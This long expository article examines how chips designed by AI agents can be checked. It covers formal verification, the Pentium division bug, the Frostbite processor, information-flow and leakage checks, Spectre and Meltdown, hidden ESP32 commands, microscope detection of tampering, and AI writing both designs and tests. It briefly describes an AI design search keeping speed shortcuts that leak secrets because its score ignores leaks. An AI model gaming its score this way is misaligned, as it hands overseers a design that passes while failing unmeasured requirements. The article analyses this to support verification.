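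Solvers don't always finish. Multipliers are notoriously difficult because the middle bits of a product depend on almost every bit of both inputs. Randal Bryant, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proved in 1991 that one popular representation of circuits for such checks grows exponentially with the width of a multiplier. The BF16 multiplier, however, is small enough to test exhaustively. For floating-point addition, which the 32-bit accumulator needs, engineers commonly divide the proof into cases by the difference between the two exponents and run the solver on each case separately.

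Model checking needs only a rule, whereas equivalence checking needs a second circuit that people already trust. For example, suppose a counter should run from 0 to 5 and start again. It has three storage cells, so it could also hold 6 or 7, and the rule is that it never does. A model checker starts a list with the reset value, 0, adds every value that can follow it, and does the same for each new value until no more appear. The finished list contains only the numbers from 0 to 5, so the rule holds however long the counter runs.

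If a designer had made a mistake and 6 followed 5, the model checker would find 6 on the sixth tick. A check of only the first five ticks would miss it. Engineers often settle for such a limited check, called bounded model checking, because a large design has too many states to list. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* against software that reports every kind of result as a simple pass. A bounded check that finds no errors does not prove the design correct, and neither does a run that timed out.

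A third technique avoids the list. The tool proves that the counter starts at a permitted value and that from any permitted value the next one is also permitted, so it only has to examine one tick. On real designs this often fails at first, because the tool also checks starting points that the circuit never reaches, and someone has to add a rule that excludes them. Finding that rule usually requires knowing how the design works.

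People who can't explain a design are at a disadvantage in proposing the additional rules that a proof may need. But software can also propose these rules, and a bad proposal does no harm because the proof tool must prove each rule before relying on it. An unexplained design may therefore be harder to prove correct, but a proof of it is as good as a proof about a design that everyone understands.

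Proofs also depend on assumptions about a block's surroundings. Wang's example is the assumption that the unit sending data holds it steady while the receiver is busy. If the real sender doesn't do this, the proof no longer applies. Whoever writes the assumptions can also get rid of an inconvenient counterexample by assuming that the situation never arises. The proof is then valid, but it doesn't show that the chip works correctly if the situation does arise.

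### The Pentium division bug

In 1993 Intel released the Pentium, a human-designed processor that used a method of division well known to specialists. The method resembles long division but produces two binary digits of the answer at a time. At each step the processor looks up the next digit in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the amount still to divide. Five entries that should have held 2 held 0. If a division used one of those entries, it produced an error that later steps couldn't correct.

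*Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which examines the circuit under a microscope, puts the rate of the Pentium's division error at about one in nine billion random divisions. Intel's testers noticed the error in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and the company quietly corrected later versions. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found that three Pentium computers gave a wrong value for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel agreed to replace the chip for everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

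In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995), Vaughan Pratt offered an explanation of why testing had missed the bug. Engineers write tests for the parts of a design that can be used, so if they believe certain table entries are unreachable, they write no test that reaches them. Random tests don't depend on what the engineers believe, and Pratt estimated that a Pentium could do nine billion divisions in only 75 minutes. Before manufacture, however, engineers have to simulate the chip, and on a simulator ten thousand times slower, the same divisions would have taken about 17 months.

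People still disagree about where the wrong entries came from. Intel blamed a script that failed to copy five entries into the circuit. *Intel's $475 million error* finds that 16 entries were missing, 11 of them harmlessly, and that the gaps match a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. Robert Colwell, who led the design of the next processor, the Pentium Pro, said that engineers shrank the table shortly before release and that testers trusted a faulty proof that this was safe. But he also said the table came from the earlier 486 processor, which had no such table.

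Pratt also concluded that proofs checked by hand do more harm than good, because they make people feel a machine check is unnecessary. The Pentium case supports this only if a faulty proof misled Intel, and Colwell's story is weak evidence that one did. Pratt's point about testing holds whichever of the three accounts is true.

If the mathematical mistake was the cause, an engineer who checked the table against the mistaken boundary would have found a perfect match. A better rule is that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, must equal the dividend, and that the remainder must be smaller than the divisor. Because this rule doesn't refer to a table, it applies to any divider, including one whose method nobody can follow. Intel's engineers could have explained their divider's method, and Tim Coe, an engineer at another company, worked it out from the wrong answers alone. But knowing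 how the divider was supposed to work did not reveal that it was wrong.

Intel began funding university research on proofs about arithmetic circuits in 1990, before the scandal, according to *Chips with Confidence*, a set of slides on formal verification at the company. The bug seems to have made this research a company priority. In early 1995, soon after the recall, Intel formed its own research group to work on such proofs. By the middle of that year the company had a demonstration of model checking for arithmetic, and over the next year the group applied the method to floating-point blocks of the Pentium Pro.

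By 2009 Intel had gone much further. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how the team made formal verification the main check of the processor's execution cluster and dropped coverage-driven testing of it entirely. The cluster, which carries out the processor's elementary operations, is a large and complicated part of a commercial chip.

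Most chips still need more than one attempt. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (September 2026) reported that only 5% of respondents working on custom and application-specific chips had achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first version back from the factory was good enough for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%, which Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) called the lowest in two decades.

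These figures need some care. Siemens EDA surveyed 604 people for the 2026 study, 320 of them about this kind of chip, so 5% is about 16 people. It recruited them as it did in 2024 but differently in earlier years, which makes the longer trend less certain. Many respondents work on processors and AI accelerators, which have especially complicated designs. Siemens also sells verification software, so it benefits if customers worry about verification.

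Faulty logic remains a major reason for a second attempt, but respondents also blamed other causes, including firmware, power and timing. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a product can fail because of how its parts interact, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. The study doesn't establish why the success rate fell. Because a failed first version means that someone found the problem before the chip went into production, the survey measures how often people get a design wrong, not how many errors reach customers.

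### Frostbite

Architect Labs, the start-up behind Redwood, announced a more ambitious design called Frostbite in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that AI agents designed and verified Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set. The company's staff chose the programs that Frostbite had to run well and, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Agenten entwerfen eine CPU-Architektur für Interaktionsnetze*, the criteria for judging it. The agents compared possible architectures, picked one and developed it as far as a layout. Nobody has manufactured Frostbite yet, so all its results come from simulation.

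Frostbite's compiler turns each program into an interaction net, a graph that the chip runs by rewriting connected pairs of nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same result. One test program searches for ways to place five queens on a five-by-five board so that none attacks another. It becomes 3,183 small operations, of which only 262 have to run in sequence. On average, about 12 operations are ready to run at any time, and Frostbite spreads them over 16 identical processing units called tiles.

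The agents first described the architecture in a 141-page English document. Architect Labs deleted it after the agents had generated the first RTL code, because many of its figures were physically unrealistic. The agents wrote the working specification in ASL, a language the company had developed. The company's reason for using ASL was that English can't capture every detail or expose every mistake.

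Software translates ASL into Lean, a language in which people and programs write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, checks every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step fails. This check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and whether or not the proof helps anyone understand the result.

The agents also wrote a software model of the whole chip in ASL, which ran about 200 times faster than simulation of the RTL code. They used the model to try out 58 changes and kept 37. They checked each change against the specification, ran it in the model, built it into the RTL code and measured power use.

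Hardwareluxx reports that the specification yielded more than 800,000 lines of Lean for the formal checking of Frostbite's 31 hardware blocks, an average of about 26,000 per block. Neither Hardwareluxx nor Tom's Hardware reports which properties the Lean code proves, and these can't be inferred from the line count. A short proof that the chip executes every instruction correctly would be worth more than a much longer set of proofs about how each block behaves after a reset.

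Architect Labs gave some idea of its intentions when it advertised for a founding engineer in formal methods to develop the specification language. An advertisement on the job site Teal, apparently the same one, describes a tool that generates the claims to prove, including that the RTL code refines the specification. Refinement means that the circuit does only what the specification allows. It would be a strong result if the agents achieved this for every block and for the blocks together. But the advertisement predates Frostbite and describes a plan.

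According to Tom's Hardware, one feature of Frostbite "was never specified by any human". A tile with nothing to do can take work from a neighbour, or go idle to save power if there is no work to take. Engineers call the first behaviour work stealing and have used it in software for decades, so it is easy to explain even though no person asked for it. It may still be in the specification, since the agents wrote that too.

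A proof about work stealing would have to cover definite rules. Hardwareluxx explains that when a program splits into several tasks, a counter records each reply and releases the next part of the program after the last task finishes. If two replies arrived on the same tick and the counter registered only one, the program would wait forever, so one rule must be that the counter registers every reply exactly once. Another might be that no task disappears or runs twice when it moves between tiles. A model checker can test such rules without an explanation of why work stealing is a good idea, but it can't detect a missing rule.

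Even a complete proof about Frostbite's logic would not establish how the design behaves physically. It reached 800 megahertz in early synthesis but only 500 in the final layout, because signals take time to travel through the gates and wires as they are actually arranged. Engineers check physical behaviour with other tools at sign-off, and with measurements once they have a chip.

### The specification still needs a reader

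Wang writes that formal verification can prove that a design meets a requirement, but not that the requirement was the right one. His example is an instruction to "preserve throughput", which might mean one transfer on every tick, a certain average under irregular traffic, or a maximum delay when the receiver is busy. An engineer could prove that a circuit satisfies any one of these and still deliver the wrong chip if a different one was intended.

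jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* relays the results of an attempt to break a software program that Lean had checked. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors, but the attempt turned up two bugs. One let an attacker stop the program from working, because nobody had written a requirement against it. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that the program needs and that the proofs had assumed to be correct.

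Hickey's account of his processor shows how much work remains for a person. He directed a small group of AI agents for five weeks, mostly in evenings and at weekends, and sent the design to a shared manufacturing run. He first wrote his aims in ordinary prose. Before building anything, the agents looked for gaps and contradictions in those aims and interviewed him about them. The agents wrote all the RTL code. Hickey decided what he wanted and read what the agents had proved, but no person read the proofs themselves.

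To make the proved claims easier to read, the agents restated each one in simpler terms. The Lean kernel checked that each original claim implied its simpler version. A reader can therefore rely on the restatements, which may omit details but can't go beyond what the agents proved. They ran to about 1,900 lines, nearly a tenth as long as the Lean code for the compiler, the operating software and the hardware tools. No report mentions restatements for Frostbite, but in the same proportion they would fill more than 70,000 lines. A team could read that much, given enough time.

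The proofs also cover only part of Hickey's processor. In the first version he submitted, 288 of the 902 storage cells, or 32%, came from code generated by machine-checked Lean. The rest came from RTL code that the agents wrote directly. For that code, equivalence checks can show that the gates match the RTL, but not that the RTL does what Hickey wanted. Hickey, who publishes these figures himself, is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't suggest that anyone could do the same.

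Both designs are ahead of ordinary practice in having a specification that a machine can read. Alastair Reid observed in *ISA Formal CAV2016* that most real hardware and software lacks one that is up to date and well tested. Without such a specification, engineers can prove selected properties of a chip, but not that the whole chip does what it should. Someone who wants to oversee an AI-designed chip should therefore ask for the specification before asking for an explanation of the circuit. Whoever reads it must know both the specification language and what the chip is for. If AI also writes the specification and the tests, that reader may be the only independent check.

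### Reliability in place of explanation

Some unexplained designs will never come with a proof of correctness. Nobody can state the behaviour of the Princeton pixel patterns as a logical formula over ones and zeros, and many digital blocks are too large for the provers to handle. Reviewers of these designs have only test results to judge them by.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report* that good test results can be enough to justify using AI systems that diagnose disease or recommend treatment, even if nobody can explain how they work. He pointed out that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. The explanations medicine did have were often incomplete or wrong, and some made useless treatments look sensible. Clinical trials can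 show that a treatment works whether or not the theory behind it is right. London concluded that proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation when knowledge of causes is this uncertain.

The argument carries over to chips fairly well. Engineers can specify what a chip should do much more exactly than doctors can specify what should happen to a patient, and they can run far more tests than a hospital can run trials. Explanations can mislead people in chip design too. For example, some parts of ArchAgent's Policy31 seemed plausible but were nearly useless.

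The main objection is that a test shows reliability only for the conditions in which someone ran it. If an engineer runs n random tests and finds no error, the error rate is below about 3 in n, with 95% confidence. To show in this way that a divider fails less than once in nine billion divisions, the engineer needs 27 billion random divisions without an error, and a Pentium could do that many in under four hours.

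But the result holds only for numbers drawn in the same way, and people don't divide random numbers. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them by one another on a model of the Pentium's divider. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. The same five table entries caused these errors, at more than 20 million times the rate for random numbers. Intel and IBM disagreed only about what people would do with the chip, yet Intel estimated that an average user would meet the bug once in 27,000 years, while IBM's analysis suggested once every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* considers IBM's examples contrived and mostly sides with Intel, since apparently only Nicely ever noticed the bug in real work.

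Performance also depends on the choice of tests. On the ten programs that the agents used to tune Frostbite, it did 6.02 times as much work per unit of energy as a conventional processor core that Architect Labs doesn't name. On 15 programs that the company held back until the end, the figure was 3.83, and on one of them it was only 1.15. Holding programs back is good practice, and without it the company would have published a much higher figure.

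Whether a chip computes correctly can also depend on physical conditions. Some of Intel's early 386 processors made errors when multiplying 32-bit numbers at certain combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. Intel sold the faulty ones for 16-bit software only.

That is close to London's own answer to the objection. He wanted regulators to limit AI systems to the specific tasks for which tests had shown them to be accurate. This is practical for a radio filter because it has one job, and engineers can measure it across its whole frequency band and operating temperature range. Its response also changes smoothly with frequency, so if it behaves well at two nearby frequencies, it will almost certainly behave well between them. Engineers can reasonably use a pixel pattern on this basis even if nobody ever explains it.

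Digital circuits give no such assurance. The Pentium could divide one pair of numbers correctly and fail on another pair that differed only in the last bit. A general-purpose processor like Frostbite also has no fixed task that a regulator could limit it to, because its owners will run programs that nobody has written yet. For such a chip, passing tests is much weaker evidence than for a filter, and the case for trusting an unexplained design depends mainly on how much of its behaviour engineers have proved correct.

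## What a chip may do beyond its specification

Engineers can prove that a processor executes every instruction correctly and still know little about what else it does. Part of the argument's second premise is that nobody can show that an unexplained design is free of unwanted functions.

Engineers can show that a chip does everything required by working through a list of requirements, which may be long but is finite. Each requirement gives them inputs to try and a result to expect. To show that the chip does nothing else, they would need a complete description of everything it may do, including how long it may take, how much power it may draw and how it may react to inputs that nobody should send. Specifications of real chips don't cover all of this.

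Even a test that covers every input to a very small circuit can miss some of its behavior. Trying every pair of inputs on Jalapeño's BF16 multiplier would check every product. But if the multiplier finished early whenever one input was zero, the test would reveal this only if it also recorded how long each multiplication took.

The risk also depends on the kind of circuit. The Princeton pixel patterns are the best-known unexplained designs, and the patterns themselves are pieces of metal with no transistors or memory. They can transmit, reflect, radiate or partly absorb a signal, and an engineer can measure this both inside and outside the intended frequency band. A processor can store a value, compare it with another and act on the result much later, so it could have far more functions that nobody asked for.

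### Checking where information can go

Engineers can prove that a processor never does particular harmful things, even though they can't prove that it does nothing beyond its specification. Many of these prohibitions concern information. For example, a secret key should not affect anything an outsider can observe.

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, give the standard definition of this property, which is called non-interference. Suppose a circuit f has a public input p and a secret input s. No information flows from the secret to the output if, for every p and any two secrets s and s′,

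f(p, s) = f(p, s′).

A circuit passes if changing the secret, with everything else held fixed, never changes the output. For example, a circuit that computes (p AND s) OR (p AND NOT s) uses the secret s, but it passes because its output always equals p. If a designer left out the second half, the output would equal s when p = 1, and the circuit would fail.

A tool can check whether a chip's secrets affect its observable outputs in much the same way as it checks whether two circuits are equivalent. It makes two copies of the design, gives them the same public inputs but lets their secrets differ, and uses a solver to search for any case in which the outputs differ. Because the design is compared with itself, nobody has to supply a trusted second circuit or explain how the design works. If the observable outputs include the signal that marks an answer as ready, the check also covers timing.

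The solver often can't handle two copies of a large processor, so engineers commonly use taint tracking instead, which adds a marker to every signal and follows the markers from the secret through a simulation. If no marker reaches the output, the secret did not affect the output in that run. But a marker can also reach the output when the secret has no effect on it. In the circuit above, markers travel through both halves and reach the output, although the output never depends on s, and someone has to deal with the false alarm.

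More precise markers cause fewer false alarms but make the design larger and the simulation slower. On the largest processor that Fan and colleagues tested, an open design with 136,000 cells, the leading earlier tool made the design nearly six times as large and the simulation 144 times slower. Their tool makes markers more precise only where a false alarm shows the need. Across the processors they tested, it cut the typical slowdown from about 35-fold to 1.8-fold. An earlier method worked on the same principle but needed people who knew the design to decide how to refine the markers. Fan and colleagues automated that step, which should help with designs that nobody knows well. Like any simulation, taint tracking still covers only the runs that someone tries.

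Information-flow checks can also find hardware Trojans, which are functions that someone has planted deliberately. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2018) applied such checks to the kind of circuit blocks that companies buy from outside suppliers. The checks identified the Trojans in a public set of test circuits, and nobody needed to know how the blocks worked inside. This is direct evidence against the claim that people must understand a design before they can find an unwanted function in it, but the evidence is limited because these checks detect only violations of rules that someone has written.

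People have to decide which flows of information from secrets the rules should allow. A ban on all of them would reject every useful security chip, because an encrypted message has to depend on the key and a password check has to reveal whether the password was right. People also have to decide what needs protecting, which engineers have mostly done by hand, according to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026).

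One case study shows how a design can work as intended and still raise a security question. It examined a module from an AI accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to the accelerator's other parts. In simulation, the researchers sent it 31 requests without any sign that the sender was authorised. The module forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the accelerator, and the other went to an unused address. The request format has no field for the sender's privileges.

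Hasan and colleagues don't call this a vulnerability, because the surrounding chip may block unauthorised requests before they reach the module. Anyone can read the module's code, and its behaviour is easy to explain. But a reviewer needs to know which part of the chip is responsible for checking privileges to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable, and can't learn this from the module alone.

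### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, in processors that gave correct results. A modern processor may wait hundreds of clock cycles for data from main memory. Meanwhile, it predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, and the program continues as if those instructions had never run.

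But the discarded work can leave traces. It may have loaded data into the cache, so that later requests for that data take a few cycles instead of hundreds. A program that measures these delays can infer what data the processor accessed during that work. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes experiments in which one program used this method to read another's memory, and others in which code in a web page read private data from the browser. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, exploited a related weakness to read memory reserved for the operating system. They found the weakness in Intel designs going back to at least 2010 and traced it to the hardware, not to a software error.

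People designed these processors and knew exactly why the chips guessed ahead, but checking them against their specification would not have exposed the problem. A processor's main specification is its instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory that programs can see. It leaves out timing so that designers are free to make the processor faster. Intel's proofs about the execution cluster of its Core i7 could therefore all be valid even if the chip leaked.

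*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap in the specification. A leakage contract requires non-interference with exceptions, which list what an observer may learn when each instruction runs. A processor satisfies the contract if an attacker watching every cycle cannot distinguish any two runs that reveal the same listed information.

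Reineke's example is a simple processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract that lets an observer learn the divisor is true of this processor. A contract that lets the observer learn only the number being divided is false, because it treats dividing that number by 42 and by 0 as identical, when the first takes 32 cycles and the second takes one. A more exact contract would let the observer learn only whether the divisor is one of the two fast values. Programmers who know the contract can keep secrets out of the divisor without knowing anything else about the circuit.

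*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves such a contract for a small processor that guesses ahead. The computer-checked proof shows that the processor's timing depends only on information the contract permits to leak. For every program that keeps secrets out of that information, this rules out all leaks through cycle-by-cycle timing, including kinds nobody has discovered yet. The proof thus establishes part of the claim that the chip does nothing beyond its specification.

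The proof also exposed an error in the contract. Lau and colleagues had left out writes to two of the registers that control interrupts, the signals that make a processor break off its work. These writes can affect what the processor does next, and therefore its timing, so the proof could not be completed until the contract included them. An earlier project that reasoned only about the instruction set had missed the same leak. Attempting a proof can therefore reveal omissions in a specification, though a proof can't show that the specification is complete.

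The proof covers only a processor that runs a small set of instructions, one program thread at a time. It assumes, without checking, how the memory system behaves, and it doesn't cover power consumption or attackers with physical access. According to Reineke, methods for proving leakage contracts still work only on relatively simple processors. Outsiders can't apply them to commercial designs because those designs are secret, and he thinks the designs are probably too complex for even their makers to apply them.

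Tests can be used on more chips than proofs can. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) describes tests of open designs before manufacture. Researchers can also test a finished commercial processor without its design files or an explanation of the design. They run one program on two inputs that should look the same under a contract, and compare the traces the two runs leave. Reineke reports that this method has uncovered previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. But a processor may still have leaks that the tests didn't find.

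Spectre and Meltdown weaken the case for explanation as a safeguard, since the engineers who could explain these processors overlooked the leaks for years. Explanation still helped the researchers who found the flaws, because they knew in general how processors guess ahead and therefore where to look. Lau and colleagues also relied on knowledge of their own processor. To complete the proof, they had to identify when an instruction is certain to finish and describe how the processor's stages stay in step. With an unexplained design, people or software would have to discover these facts. A mistake about them would make the proof fail, but it could not produce a false guarantee.

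AI could make leaks more common for a different reason. A circuit can run faster by finishing early on easy inputs, as Reineke's divider does. A search that scores designs on speed, power and area will tend to keep such a shortcut, and the score doesn't penalize the resulting leak. ArchAgent, whose published score measured speed, rewrote cache policies, which affect the delays that Spectre exploits. By contrast, a multiplier that always takes one cycle leaks nothing through its cycle count, even if nobody can explain how it works.

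Human designers are under the same pressure. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (Hastings, 2020) argues that security usually reduces performance or increases power use or chip area, and that makers avoid these tradeoffs because customers can't tell a secure chip from an insecure one. Penalizing leakage in the score of an AI search would be easier than changing a design team's habits, but a company would still need to want more secure chips.

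### The ESP32's undocumented commands

A chip can also have functions that its maker knows about and its users don't. The ESP32, made by Espressif, costs about €2 and connects household devices by Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Espressif said in 2023 that it had sold a billion of them. On 6 March 2025 the security company Tarlogic told a conference in Madrid that the chip accepted 29 commands its maker had not documented. Some of them could read and change the chip's memory.

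Tarlogic's announcement called this a backdoor, a word that suggests a secret entrance for intruders. It warned that attackers could use the commands to impersonate trusted devices and infect phones, locks or medical equipment. CNX Software reported that others disputed the word, and on 9 March Tarlogic added a correction saying "hidden feature" was more appropriate. It still said the commands could help someone tamper with chips in the supply chain.

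Espressif replied that engineers use the commands to find faults. Jain (2025) explained for the company in *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands* that nobody can trigger them by radio or over the internet unless the device has another vulnerability. In most products, the software able to send the commands already has full control of the chip, so they give it no new powers. But in a less common arrangement, a separate computer controls the ESP32 through a cable, and an intruder who had taken over that computer could use the commands to alter the chip's behaviour.

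Espressif promised to disable the debugging commands and document its other special commands. In May, Espressif's *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025) announced software updates that did both, though some versions had yet to receive them. Espressif could not have changed the circuits of a billion chips already sold, but it knew what the commands were and could switch off access to them in software.

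The two companies mostly agreed on the technical facts. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, took a middle position in *Tarlogic discovers undocumented HCI commands in Espressif's ESP32 module*. It considered the commands no security risk by themselves, but bad practice that makes an attacker's work easier. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), classes them as "Hidden Functionality". That label is accurate and leaves open whether anyone meant harm. Tarlogic offered no evidence that anyone did.

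These commands were undocumented, but Tarlogic could work out what they did once it looked. Hackaday's *The ESP32 Bluetooth Backdoor That Wasn't* (2025) points out that they were in publicly available code and that Bluetooth chips normally have commands of this kind. The Bluetooth standard sets aside 1,024 codes for manufacturers' own commands, so a tester could send all of them and note which ones get a reply. A reply would show that a command exists, but not everything it can do.

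An owner with the RTL code could go further and try to prove that no command outside the published list ever changes protected memory. The proof would require the list and this rule, but no explanation of the rest of the chip. Customers can't attempt it because they don't have the code. Likewise, when Chinese regulators demanded in 2025 that Nvidia explain alleged hidden functions in its chips, the company was in a far better position than they were to check for them.

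With the ESP32, someone at the manufacturer could explain what the commands were for. AI design could remove that safeguard. No person asked for Frostbite's work stealing, but Architect Labs noticed it and could explain it. If design agents added a debugging command and nobody noticed, neither the chip's owner nor its customers would know about it. To catch such commands, software can extract a complete list of commands and registers from the RTL code, and a person can compare it with the documentation. This check would miss a function that arises from the interaction of many parts and isn't visible as a separate item in the code, like the timing behaviour of Thompson's tone circuit.

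### Comparing a chip with its layout

Everything so far concerns the design, but the factory could also make a chip that differs from the layout it received, by mistake or because someone changed it deliberately. Proofs about the RTL code don't rule this out, because they apply to the code and not the manufactured chip.

In 2023 Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested whether people could find such differences with a microscope. One of them, Thorben Moos, had designed several chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and their layouts. They could not alter finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the layouts. The others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*).

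They used chemicals and mechanical tools to expose the lowest layers of each chip, which hold the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that carry out logical operations. They then took several thousand images with an electron microscope. Software lined up the images with the layout and compared the two cell by cell.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, a success rate of 92.5%. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. At 28 nanometres, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The overall success rate is therefore weak evidence of how many changes the team would find on newer chips, whose features are smaller still. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives 3 and 2 nanometres as examples of today's advanced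 processes.

The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. A person can look through 500 images, but at that rate of false alarms, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000. Becker expected better results from a clean room and microscopes built for chips, and he thought machine learning could probably catch the changes the team had missed. The team published its images, layouts and software so that others could try.

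Detection has since improved in some ways. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) reviews a recent method that compares vias, the vertical connections between layers, in microscope images and the design files. Another group placed protected sample cells in the chip itself, from which a detection program can learn what each cell should look like in that chip. Inspectors therefore don't need a separate chip known to be genuine.

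The comparison works equally well whether or not anyone can explain the design, because the software only compares shapes and doesn't need to determine what a circuit is for. A pixel pattern might even be an easy case, since its file specifies where there should and shouldn't be metal. If inspectors find a real difference, an unexplained design could make it harder to work out what that difference does, but they could still simulate both versions and compare the results.

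Secrecy is a much greater obstacle, because inspectors need the layout to compare with their microscope images. The method that uses vias also requires details of the factory's cell library, and only the designer can put sample cells into a chip. Exposing the lower layers destroys the chip, so inspectors have to assume that the chips they didn't open are the same. If an unwanted function was already in the layout when the owner sent it to the factory, the comparison won't reveal it, because the chip will match the file.

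## When AI also writes the tests

Every check on a chip depends on a decision about what to look for, and AI now makes many of these decisions as well as designing the chip. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 industry survey in which the average project peaked at more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, and the designers spent half their time on verification. Checking therefore took the work of about 20 people out of 26, so most of the work remains if AI speeds up only the designing.

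Lee and colleagues use software figures to estimate the effect, because nobody has comparable figures for chips. In a 2019 study, developers at Microsoft spent 44% of their time on coding, fixing bugs, testing, reviewing code and writing documentation. If AI did all of this ten times faster and everything else took as long as before, the developers would get through 1.66 times as much work. But testing and code review account for 13 of the 44 percentage points. If people kept doing those at the old speed, the developers would get through only about 1.39 times as much, so companies have a commercial reason to hand the checking to AI too.

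### Why designers and testers work apart

Suppose a chip's specification allows ordinary software to write "up to address 4". The architect meant addresses 0 to 3, because address 4 holds a secret key. A designer who thinks "up to" includes 4 will build a circuit that lets software overwrite the key. If the same designer writes the test, it will check that a write to address 4 succeeds, and the circuit will pass. A second engineer writing the test might read "up to" as excluding 4. The circuit would then fail, and the two engineers would have to ask the architect.

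Software and hardware engineers have long kept design and testing separate for this reason. Lee and colleagues report many cases in which AI now generates both the design and the tests.

Separate people can also make the same mistake. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson described an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote programs from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than unrelated mistakes would explain. Having different people design and test a chip was therefore never a complete safeguard.

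Passing the tests is even weaker evidence if one AI model writes both the design and the tests, because the same model has interpreted the specification twice. Two different models may also share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one benchmark. It is safer to ask a person who hasn't seen the design what should happen at address 4.

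### Infineon's five circuits

*Hey AI, Generate Me a Hardware Code!* (Gadde, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the chipmaker Infineon, describes a system in which one AI agent plans the design from a specification and another plans the checks from the same document. The researchers argue that using one source keeps the design and the checks from diverging. It does prevent designers and testers from working from different documents. But both agents ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so their agreement is weak evidence that either had read the specification correctly.

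The agents wrote RTL code for five small open-source circuits and then wrote rules for a formal tool to prove. A person stepped in when they got stuck.

| Circuit | Coverage by AI alone | Coverage after human help | Counterexamples at first | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum generator | 73% | 100% | 8 | 55 minutes |
| Error-correcting code | 94% | 96% | 8 | 50 minutes |
| Queue | 92% | 97% | 11 | 35 minutes |
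| Lemming (a small controller) | 96% | 97% | 3 | 30 minutes |
| Timer | 84% | 96% | 22 | 45 minutes |

All five circuits ended above 95% coverage, and most of the remainder was code that no input could reach. These are good results for less than an hour of human work per circuit, but for three of the five, none of the AI's versions was both complete and correct until a person intervened. The AI was GPT-4o, and current models are much better, so that failure rate is out of date.

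The agents proposed 115 rules, and the formal tool found 52 counterexamples. A counterexample shows that the circuit and the rule disagree, but not which of them is wrong. People revised or removed rules until all the remaining ones held. That is the right response to a mistaken rule, but it discards evidence of a fault if the circuit was wrong. Someone who knows what the circuit is for has to decide which is wrong each time.

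The number of rules was a poor guide to their quality. For the checksum generator, the agents' 16 rules covered 73% of the design, while the 11 that remained after human revision covered all of it.

### Full coverage and a missed fault

Even 100% coverage doesn't rule out a mistake like the one at address 4. Suppose the specification now states clearly that software may write only to addresses 0 to 3, but the designer types "less than or equal to 4" instead of "less than 4". A test writes to address 0, then 7, then 0 again. It passes if the circuit allows the first write, refuses the second and allows the third, which the circuit does.

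Every line of the code has now run. The three address bits and the output have each switched both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. If the list of behaviours to test is "permitted write" and "refused write", the test has covered those too. Coverage is 100% by all these measures, but software can still overwrite the key.

Adding address 4 to the test would reach the fault, but might not reveal it. The test must also check that the circuit rejects the write. The circuit still passes if the test never checks the output, or if the test's author believes the write should succeed.

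Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, set out to measure how often AI-written tests miss faults in this way. They took 31 designs that they treated as correct and made four faulty versions of each, 124 in all. Each fault weakened a security rule, for instance by leaving out a permission check. They kept only faults that could be triggered by permitted inputs and that changed the design's outputs.

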